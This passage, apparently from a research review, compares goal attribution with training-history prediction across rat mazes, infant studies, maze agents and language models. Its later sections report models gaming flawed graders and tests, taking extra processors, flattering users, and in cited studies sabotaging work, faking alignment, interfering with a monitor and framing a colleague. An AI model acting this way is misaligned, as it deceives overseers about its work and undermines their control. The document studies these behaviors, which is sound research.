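Students who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. The correlation was modest (0.32), and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had wrongly predicted that all the students would fall into a single goal-directed group. But their explanation fits the finding that extra training did not strengthen the supposed habits, so an apparent habit may be a goal that the experimenter failed to remove.

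### Blocking the path

In 1930, Tolman and Honzik tested rats in a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths shared a final stretch. The rats learned to take the short path, and to take the medium one if a barrier blocked the short path before the two joined. The experimenters then moved the barrier to the shared stretch, so that only the long path led to food. In training, rats that turned back from the barrier had always taken the medium path next. Tolman and Honzik reported that the rats now tended to choose the long path, and called this insight.

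Other psychologists soon questioned that interpretation. The title of a 1937 paper by Kuo, *Forced movement or insight?*, suggests that the way a rat has to move to leave a blocked alley might instead determine which path it enters next.

A better-known maze from 1946 has met similar doubts. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) describes how rats practiced one route for four nights and then found it blocked in a new maze with several other paths. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish reported that rats could pick a shortcut to the goal, which became a standard argument that animals carry mental maps. But a lamp lit the last part of the original route, so the rats might have headed for the light. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) reports that psychology textbooks leave out the follow-up studies. Moving a barrier can separate goals from habits only if no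 visible cue also leads to the right path.

### Three kinds of learner

A system that can adapt to a spoiled reward may not be able to adapt to a blocked route, even though the two seem to test the same ability. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) showed this by comparing reward revaluation, which changes how much an outcome is worth, with transition revaluation, which changes which outcome a situation leads to.

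Suppose a person learns two sequences. A1 leads to A2 and then A3, which pays 10, while B1 leads to B2 and then B3, which pays 1. The person then sees only the later parts of the sequences, with one change. Either the payments swap, so that A3 pays 1 and B3 pays 10, or the links swap, so that A2 leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3. In both cases B1 has become the better place to start, although the person has not revisited A1 or B1. What a learner now chooses depends on what it stored:

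| Type of learner | What it stores | Choice after the payments swap | Choice after the links swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | The total value of each starting point | A1 | A1 |
| Successor representation | Where each starting point eventually leads, and what each place pays | B1 | A1 |
| Model-based | Each single link, and what each place pays | B1 | B1 |

The successor representation calculates the value of a starting point s as the sum, over all places j, of M(s, j) × R(j). Here R(j) is the reward at place j, and M(s, j) is how often the learner expects to visit j after s, with later visits counting for less. A new reward changes R, so the value changes immediately. A new link between places should change M, but the learner updates M only by traveling the whole route again, so until then it still expects A1 to lead to A3.

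Outcome devaluation changes only R, so it can distinguish a model-free learner from the other two but can't tell those two apart. A rat that stops pressing for spoiled food might be working through the consequences step by step or combining a stored forecast of where pressing leads with the food's new value. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers had traditionally treated both kinds of revaluation as measures of model-based learning.

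In the first experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, 58 people played 20 games of this kind. Their preferences shifted more when the rewards swapped than when the links did, which would not be expected of a purely model-based learner. But they also shifted more when the links changed than in control games where nothing changed, which rules out a pure successor representation. A mixture of the two fits both results. People also took longer to answer after the links changed, as they might if they had to recalculate the route. In a second experiment, people chose their own way through a series of rooms, and they again adapted better to new rewards.

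### Infants as forecasters

Experiments on infants use the same kinds of change to test whether they attribute goals to others, not whether they have goals themselves. The infant is the observer who has to predict what an agent will do.

In an experiment by Woodward (1998), infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. The toys then swapped places, and the hand reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that the 6- and 9-month-olds in Woodward's experiment looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy in the old place. They showed no such pattern when an inanimate object, rather than a hand, touched the toy. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reproduced the main result, with 19 of 24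 infants looking longer at the reach for the new toy, but found that infants' predictive eye movements did not match their looking times. An infant's surprise at an event may therefore be poor evidence that the infant had predicted a different one.

An infant can also link a hand with a toy without understanding that the hand moves in order to get the toy. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, makes this criticism and describes a stronger test by Gergely and colleagues (1995). Infants watched a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the ball either made the same jump, now unnecessary, or went straight across. One-year-olds looked longer at the old jump even though the straight path was new to them, and a later study found the same at nine months.

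Other infants first saw the obstacle behind the ball, where it blocked nothing. They watched the same jump and the same two endings, but did not look longer at the ending with the jump. This works like a usefulness control because the obstacle is present in both conditions but makes the jump necessary in only one. A skeptic could reply that infants know detours are unusual, and that those in the control group had grown used to pointless detours.

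Even if infants expect efficient action, they need not be thinking about minds. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Csibra and Gergely argue that an infant can predict the ball's path from the obstacle and the end point, without supposing that the ball believes or wants anything. An observer can use the same "as if" attribution to predict a bear's hibernation.

### Ruling out simple cues

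*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) turned the infant studies into a benchmark for AI models. A model watches an animated shape move toward objects, then rates how surprising the shape's behavior is in another video. The model is correct when it rates the behavior as more surprising in the version where the shape acts inconsistently or inefficiently than in the version where it acts sensibly, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

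The benchmark varies each scene to keep models from passing by using shortcuts. In the basic detour test, a model could succeed with the rule "expect a jump if there is an obstacle", so other versions keep an obstacle in view but out of the shape's path, make it smaller, or add a door or bridge. A model could pass those versions by always expecting the straightest path, so in another version the surprising video shows the shape moving straight through a wall.

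Shu and colleagues compared two models. The first, ToMnet-G, is a neural network that learns to predict paths from training videos. After training on every type of trial, it scored 90 percent, close to a single human observer's 91 percent. When they left one type at a time out of its training, its average fell to 65 percent. Its score on the wall trials fell from 100 percent to 5 percent, which means it rated moving through a wall as less surprising than a possible route in 19 out of 20 pairs.

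The second model, BIPaCK, assumes that agents weigh rewards against effort, and uses a physics simulator to work out what they should do. Its score fell only from 96 to 94 percent. But Shu and colleagues had generated the animations by giving each shape a preferred object and moving it there, so BIPaCK's central assumption was true by design. Its success shows that goal attribution generalizes well when the agents do have simple goals. Researchers testing AI systems have to find out whether a trained network is such an agent.

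### What carries over to AI systems

Many of the precautions apply directly to AI. Withholding food during a test keeps an animal from learning from the results of its actions, and fixing a network's weights partly does the same. But a language model can still adapt to feedback within a conversation, so the experimenter also has to hide whether its actions are working. The experimenter should separately check that the system has registered the change, since rats and students who hadn't could appear to act out of habit. People adapt better to changes in rewards than to changes in what leads to what, so an AI system that responds to a change in reward may still fail when its usual route is blocked.

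AI experiments have a clear advantage over animal experiments because an experimenter can restore a saved copy of a network and present a different surprise to the same learner, while a rat can encounter a surprise for the first time only once. The idea that long practice turns goals into habits is a less reliable guide, because it has often failed to hold in people.

The experiments differ most in how much the experimenter controls the learner's history. Adams and Dickinson decided when their rats encountered the lever and each food, and they taught the rats to press the lever and to associate a food with illness in separate sessions. A researcher who trains a small network from scratch in a simulated maze has even more control, because every experience the network has had can be recorded. A researcher testing a pretrained language model has much less, because the training text already includes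 many descriptions of people who stop working for something worthless or find another way around a closed road.

If a language model stops taking an action after reading that the result has lost its value, it may have worked out the consequences, or it may have continued a pattern that is common in text. The inference from the rat experiment depends on the rat never having learned together that the action produces the result and that the result has lost its value. The experimenter usually can't establish this for a language model. Invented objects and actions help only partly, because they remove the familiar words but keep the familiar pattern of giving up on something that is no longer worthwhile.

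## Predicting maze agents' choices from their training history

Researchers who train a small agent from scratch in a simulated maze know everything it has experienced, so they can check how well that history predicts its behavior in new mazes. Many of these experiments use a design that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) presented in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During training, two features of the environment always occur together, so an agent earns the same reward whichever one it follows. The experimenter then separates the two features and observes where the agent goes.

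### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

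*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this kind of failure more broadly. A system's behavior is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. A failure counts only if the system could have done what its designers intended in the new setting, since otherwise it failed through lack of ability.

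By this standard, the CoinRun agent's behavior in the new levels is consistent with the goal "reach the end of the level" and not with "get the coin". But the result doesn't show whether goals or training data predict behavior better. An observer who thinks the agent's goal is to reach the end expects it to run right, and so does an observer who notices that running right and jumping over obstacles earned the reward in every training level. The Bayes factor between these two accounts is therefore close to 1.

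Further tests made the habit explanation harder to dismiss. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. An agent whose goal was to be next to the wall, where the coin had always been, should have stopped there. The researchers concluded that its goal was to move right, which is very hard to distinguish from a habit of moving right. An earlier report on the same project, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), had suggested that training favored this policy because it is simple in terms of the agent's actions.

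In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a script that always moved right and sometimes jumped. With the coins in random places, the agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of levels and the script in 55.5 percent. The researchers thought the agent's small advantage could come entirely from learning to avoid monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also applied the agents-and-devices procedure of Orseau and colleagues to paths in a small grid. The procedure gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, but they had generated that path by making a simulated agent head for that location. As in the original tests of the procedure, the device hypotheses did not incorporate training history.

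The mix of training levels strongly affected what agents did. When just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin much less often. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three kinds of maze where a mouse could pursue either the rewarded target or a substitute, and varied the share of training levels that separated the two. With standard training, the mouse kept pursuing the substitute until that share reached about 1 percent in one kind of maze and about 10 percent in the other two.

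Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels separates the two targets. A policy that always pursues the substitute loses reward only in those levels, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible score, it can stop at this one when α is no larger than ε. They also tried a training method designed to find levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. It usually picked out the rare levels that separated the targets, so training needed fewer of them.

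The bound shows when training can leave an agent pursuing the wrong target, but not which target it will pursue. That depends on which features the network learns most easily.

### Color or shape

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which suggested that agents generalize by color rather than shape.

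Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents. They found that the game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which had made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20 percent of the time. They fixed this problem and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and its training mazes. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

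When the line was green, though, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some agents had learned to detect the yellow line mainly through the red channel. A pure green line doesn't appear in that channel, so these agents went to the gem, while agents that relied on the green channel went to the line. Chance seems to have largely determined which channel an agent came to rely on.

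Ramanauskas and Şimşek supported this with agents trained on black backgrounds, which split about evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line. An agent's choice between the lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how often the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But the channels don't explain all of the agents' preferences. Agents trained to reach a red line, which is visible in only one channel, also split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected these agents to make the same choice and could not explain why they didn't.

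This is an example of the granularity problem that Rajcic and Søgaard raised with a mouse and its cheese. "It wants yellow things" and "it wants things that are bright in the red channel" fit the original choice equally well, and the test with the green line distinguishes them. The random seeds also limit forecasts from training data. Someone who knew the training procedure but not the seed could give the odds that an agent would choose the green line, but could not predict a particular agent's choice.

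### One score for each object

Brown and Young proposed predicting a system's goals from its training history, and they tested the idea on agents with many different histories. Their mazes were 8-by-8 grids with random walls. They trained agents on objects that were red, blue or black and shaped like a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring. For testing, they added one color, green, and two shapes, circles and hollow diamonds, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs.

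The researchers trained 298 agents using 190 training pipelines. Each pipeline had one or two stages, and each stage rewarded the agent for reaching one particular object. Some stages also included a distractor, a second object that was not the goal. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. In each episode, the agent could reach either object or neither.

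Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. If objects A and B have scores V(A) and V(B), the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a 200-point lead for A gives about 76 percent.

To check the scores, the researchers fitted them to three-quarters of each agent's object pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often for 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs. The agents' choices were consistent enough to look like preferences, since one score per object can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

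These preferences also followed patterns across agents. Shape usually mattered more than color, and the cross had the strongest effect of any feature. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, also the color of the maze walls, had the weakest effect.

Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to their convolutional network, a type designed for images, because earlier research found that such networks tend to classify images by shape. But the agents that chose the yellow gem over the red line also used convolutional networks, so the network type can't fully explain why agents followed shape in one experiment and color in the other. Neither result supports a general rule about which feature agents will follow.

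The order of training mattered too. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. When the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, but the agent formed a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on another red object before the red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

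### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences by simulating its training with a very small model. It works in five steps:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each color and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Represent the agent by a list w of ten latent values, which all start at the same number. "Latent" means that they belong to the forecaster's model. Nobody reads them from the network.
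3. Calculate an object's value as v = φ · Sw. The saliency matrix S determines how quickly training makes each feature valuable and how much training on one feature affects another.
4. Turn the values into probabilities. The chance of reaching an object is proportional to eᵛ, and reaching neither object has a value of 0.
5. Simulate training by changing w in small steps that increase the probability of reaching the rewarded object. A bonus with weight τ favors keeping some randomness in the choice. If there is a second stage, start it from the w that the first stage produced.

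The matrix S, the weight τ and the starting value contain 57 adjustable numbers in total, shared by all 298 agents. Each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. Brown and Young chose the 57 numbers to make the simulated choices match the observed ones as closely as possible.

Without a distractor, the simulation settles when the value of the training object reaches 1/τ. The settings of w that give the object this value form a hyperplane (a straight line in two dimensions). Every step moves w directly toward the hyperplane, so w ends at its projection, the point on the hyperplane closest to where w started. A second stage projects w from that point onto the hyperplane for the second object.

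If w starts at zero, training on an object g gives any other object φ′ the value

v(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g).

The fraction measures how similar the two objects are, with the matrix SSᵀ setting how much each feature counts. It equals 1 for the training object itself.

In a simplified example with two features, redness and cross shape, S has 1 for redness, 2 for cross shape, and 0 elsewhere, so SSᵀ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. 1/τ is 5. A red cross is (1, 1), a white cross is (0, 1), and a red ball is (1, 0) if we ignore the ball's own shape.

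After training on the red cross, the white cross has a value of 5 × 4/5 = 4 and the red ball has a value of 5 × 1/5 = 1. The odds of choosing the white cross over the red ball are e³ to 1, so when the agent goes to one of the two, it should choose the white cross about 95 percent of the time.

A second stage then trains the agent on the red ball. The first stage left w at (1, 2), which gives the ball a value of 1. Its target value is 5, so training moves w to (5, 2). The value of cross shape is still 4. If the stages are reversed, training on the ball moves w to (5, 0). The red cross then already has a value of 5 because it is red, so training on it changes nothing, and the agent never learns to value cross shape.

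| Training | Value of red ball | Value of white cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ball | 5 | 4 |
| Red ball, then red cross | 5 | 0 |

The projection therefore explains why early values persist and why a familiar feature can prevent an agent from learning a new one. The second effect was weaker in the real agents than in this example, because training on the second object still changed their preferences somewhat.

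The fitted matrix also shows how training on one feature affects the value of others. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which never appeared in training. Ignoring the slightly negative starting value, Brown and Young's fitted numbers imply that an agent trained on a red cross should value a blue cross about 63 percent as much as the red cross, and a red ring about 25 percent as much.

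### How well training history predicts choices

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler versions and with a baseline that gives equal odds to reaching either object or neither. The table shows the average KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Lower values are better, and zero means a perfect forecast.

| Forecasting model | Held-out pipelines | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
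|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Values combinations of features, but no influence between features | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No influence between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The middle column shows the most demanding test. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, so the data contained no example of a second stage changing what an agent had learned in the first. The model's error in predicting the choices of two-stage agents was still about half that of the baseline. The predictions became much worse when the first stage was left out, but only slightly worse when just the order of the stages was ignored, so order has a small effect on most choices.

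A forecaster who has already watched an agent choose can do better. Brown and Young fitted a separate value for every agent and object, 7,152 numbers in all, which reduced the error to 0.092, the lowest possible for any model of this type that gives each object one value. On the same data, the 57-number model had an error of 0.151, about 79 percent of the way from the error of equal odds to that limit.

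In 87.7 percent of clear cases, it also correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. This fell to 79.0 percent when Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The lower figure is more comparable to the 89.7 percent for Elo scores, which came from watching the same agent choose between other pairs. The agent's own choices therefore predicted its behavior better than its training history did, but the history can be used before anyone has seen that agent make a choice.

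### Preferences learned from training

These results support part of each side's case. The agents' choices are coherent, as an observer who attributes goals to them would expect. But someone who knew only that an agent had pursued red crosses could not predict whether it would prefer a blue cross or a red ring, because an agent pursuing either crosses or red things would have earned full reward. Brown and Young's model can make that prediction from the training history and the similarity between objects.

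Brown and Young fitted the matrix to some pipelines and used it to predict the choices of agents from others, so they did not choose the relevant similarities after seeing the result. But fitting the matrix required watching trained agents in test mazes, so they could not have made the forecast from a description of the training alone.

The model also uses something much like goals. It predicts how much an agent values each object, then assumes that the agent will tend to reach the one it values more. It doesn't predict the route, even though the walls differ from maze to maze. Because the model combines goal attribution with data-similarity prediction, the experiment can't show which works better. It is stronger evidence that training history can be used to predict which goal to attribute.

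The agents also never needed a new way to reach a goal. They had all learned to move through random mazes to an object, and every test required the same skill with different objects. A network that had only learned to move toward whatever most resembled its training object could produce the same scores. To test whether goals can predict unfamiliar methods, an experiment needs a situation where the familiar actions are not enough.

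The forecasts also come from a narrow set of agents. Brown and Young used one network architecture, one reinforcement learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with no more than two stages of training. They trained each agent with a single random seed, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that changing only the seed could change which object an agent preferred. Brown and Young point out that their many combinations of colors and shapes partly make up for this. An effect that appears across many agents is unlikely to come from one unusual seed. But without retraining each agent with different seeds, they can't tell how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

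The model also depends on knowing the relevant features in advance. Brown and Young built every object from ten known colors and shapes, and assumed that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Even when they fitted the feature values to each agent's own choices, the error was 0.125, compared with 0.092 when every object could have its own value. Some of the agents' preferences therefore depended on combinations of color and shape that a sum can't capture.

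## Language models tested on kinds of task left out of training

In every test, the maze agents had to walk to an object, as they had in training. Developers of language models can run a stricter test by leaving a whole kind of task, or "environment family", out of training. Suppose a model learns to cheat on automatically scored programming problems. Testing it on another such problem would only give it a new instance of a task it trained on. A stricter test would be a chess match on a computer whose files the model can edit, because that kind of task was left out of training.

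If training gives a model a general drive for reward, its cheating should increase by a fairly similar amount across all families of tasks where it can game the score. A model that learned particular tricks should instead cheat much more than before on tasks close to its training and only a little more on distant ones.

### Two models that learned to cheat

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), tested this with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b, two models whose weights anyone can download. They trained both by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with flawed scoring, some adapted from existing collections and some they wrote themselves. The models were not told about the flaws and found the first exploits on their own.

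Most earlier experiments offered one to three exploits that always worked, so a model could memorize one and ignore the problem. Yudelson and Ivanov varied the tests from task to task so that the model would have to study each one. This only partly worked, because both models found a trick that defeated every test in the main custom environment, although neither came to rely on it.

By the end of training, both models cheated often. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" in its reasoning first, while Kimi never did.

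The held-out tests included the chess environment, School of Reward Hacks, whose tasks go beyond coding, and ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating. The trained models tried to cheat much more often than the original models, and succeeded more often. In another new environment, a model could speed up a calculation by taking more processors than the rules permitted. Cheating there rose steadily during training, mostly because models did the long calculations before the timed part began, a trick that Yudelson and Ivanov had not expected. But the models had used a similar trick in training, so a forecaster with a list of the trained exploits might have predicted it.

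The models cheated much less in other environments. Yudelson and Ivanov expected the trained models to cheat every time in an environment that resembled their training, but the models did not. In a maze environment, the model could have looked through the files, found the program that calculated its reward and noticed that it was easy to game. It rarely looked, but it succeeded when it did. In a number-guessing environment, both models took the best-rewarded action once they had found it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. In the transcripts, a model often tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped.

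Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of transferable strategies and a slight preference for using them. They argue that if training had produced a general drive for reward, the gains would have been "fairly even" wherever there was a reward to game.

### Weak drive or weak ability

That argument holds only if the models were about equally able to cheat everywhere. A model with a strong drive for reward could still show uneven gains because it is bad at finding flaws in unfamiliar systems. Yudelson and Ivanov accept that limited ability may explain part of the result. They also accept that their training may have been too short or not varied enough, and almost all of the tasks involved software. Kimi's training went less well than GPT-OSS's, and a small penalty for long answers may have discouraged exploration. The lack of cheating in the environment that resembled training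 is a problem for data-similarity prediction too, since a forecaster using that method would have expected cheating there.

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, shows how to separate inclination from ability. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types, all in coding problems. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20b and Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, each succeeded on about 35 percent of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5 percent. The two models were about equally able to cheat, so ability can't explain the difference. Adding a similar request to Yudelson and Ivanov's maze experiment would help show whether the model missed the flaw because it couldn't find it or because it wasn't inclined to look.

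EleutherAI's result also shows that fine-tuning data alone can't fully predict a model's behavior. Both models trained on the same examples, but only one readily generalized to new exploits without being told to. The difference must come from something else about the models, such as their earlier training.

If a model shows a trained behavior less often on a harder task, an experimenter might also wrongly conclude that the task is less like the training data. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models trained in an environment with a scoring flaw also cheated on two other coding benchmarks, but less often on the harder one, where cheating successfully took more skill.

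Training a model to exploit one kind of task sometimes makes it exploit other kinds. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training on sycophancy raised the gaming of coding tests from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. A coding trick doesn't help a model flatter someone, so these models must have learned something broader than a list of exploits. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) used four environments with different kinds of flaw, including one where the model could tamper with its own score and one where it graded its own answers. It reports that exploits transferred "in structured but limited ways", which fits neither a universal drive for reward nor a set of isolated tricks.

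The best evidence for a broader drive comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied two reward-hacking models that the research organization Redwood Research had built from GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5. These are probably Yudelson and Ivanov's models, though Højmark and colleagues don't say so. They fine-tuned copies of each model on invented documents about which of two equivalent coding styles an automatic grader prefers. In these documents, some other authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite style. Half the copies were trained on documents in which the grader preferred the first style, and half on documents in which it preferred the second. The difference between the two halves in how often they used a given style shows how far the model follows the grader. On short Python tasks, that difference averaged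 33 percentage points for the original GPT-OSS and 86 for its reward-hacking version. For Kimi, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for the reward-hacking version.

The documents never mentioned the exploits from training, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. This seems to contradict the toolkit explanation, but the two experiments made different demands. In the style test, the model already had information about what the grader rewarded and could easily produce it. In the maze, it had to search for a flaw without any information that one existed. Training may have made the models more likely to pursue a reward they have information about, but not much more likely to search for one. The number-guessing result also supports this interpretation. However, the style tests all involved code, so they don't show that the tendency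 extends to task families very different from those in training.

### When misbehavior spreads beyond cheating

Learning to cheat might also change how a model behaves when there is no score to game. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, to researchers' surprise, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the model's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned.

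MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning later that year. Their models learned to cheat in the company's production coding environments. In other tests, the same models sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to be aligned.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no such misalignment. About 1 percent of their models' answers to Betley's questions were misaligned. On the six tests from the Anthropic study, the models scored close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before training. They also tried to provoke misalignment by adding prompts during training that forbade reward hacking and called it evil, so that a model would have to defy its instructions to earn reward. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, and the misalignment scores hardly changed.

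Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute partially reproduced the Anthropic study, with mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), they trained GPT-OSS and Olmo 3 models on contest programming problems with three exploits. Olmo 3's whole training process is public. In some runs, a prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In others, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits. After one run with documents, the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials of one test, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of Betley's questions.

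| Study | Models | Training | Information about exploits | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o and others | Fine-tuning on insecure code | Examples of the bad behavior itself | 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's models | Reinforcement learning in production environments | Documents or prompts | Strong and consistent |
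| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Reinforcement learning with three exploits | Documents, prompts or both | High on a few tests, low on the rest |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | Reinforcement learning with many exploits | None | Close to zero |

These studies differ in several ways at once, so nobody can yet say which difference explains the results. The results do rule out some simple explanations, such as Kimi and GPT-OSS being immune to broad misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov made both models broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on examples, as Betley and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. That comparison suggests that the training method matters, although the training data changed too.

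The choice of model probably matters as well. GPT-OSS 120b is the only model that the last two studies share, and their results for it mostly agree. In the UK study, it showed little increase in misalignment when prompts described the exploits. Olmo had the highest scores in that study.

Documents about reward hacking might teach a model to see cheating as part of a malicious character. In the UK study, the documents raised the misalignment scores of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. But the documents aren't necessary for misalignment, which also appeared in both that study and Anthropic's when prompts described the exploits instead.

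The effect of exploit variety is harder to assess. Golechha and colleagues suggested that more varied exploits would cause more misalignment, because a model could no longer memorize them. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied exploits and found less misalignment. They suggested that variety may lead a model to learn separate strategies rather than one identity as a cheat, but acknowledged that they developed this explanation after seeing their results. Anthropic's environments were probably at least as varied, which counts against this explanation.

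Some of the disagreement may also come from measurement. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. Golechha and colleagues replaced the Anthropic study's judges because those judges had counted confused or garbled answers as misaligned. The difference between rates of 1 and 2.5 percent therefore means little, but differences in judging are unlikely to explain the gap between a rate near zero and one of 65 percent.

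### Where the misbehavior appears

Similarity to the training data helps predict where emergent misalignment appears, even though the misbehavior can seem unrelated to that data, as when a model trained on insecure code praises Nazis. When Betley and colleagues added coding cues to their test questions, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 percent.

Dubiński and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but to 22.3 percent when prompted to format its answers as Python strings. In another experiment, they trained the model on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. It then gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and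 never to one who was bored on a road trip.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how similar test prompts were to the fine-tuning prompts before fine-tuning the model. A language model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. Li and colleagues averaged the original model's lists for the fine-tuning prompts, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. In the original models, the average was −0.07.

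This partly answers the complaint that a forecaster can choose the relevant similarity after seeing the result. Li and colleagues reported the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, but the correlation held across many layers. A more serious problem is that, for three of their four datasets (all but insecure code), the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

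Two other results support the view that training data matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' internal representations of prompts, taken before fine-tuning, to predict how misaligned the answers would be afterward. Their predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions. When Li and colleagues changed the format of datasets but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. Superficial features can also mislead experimenters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to response length.

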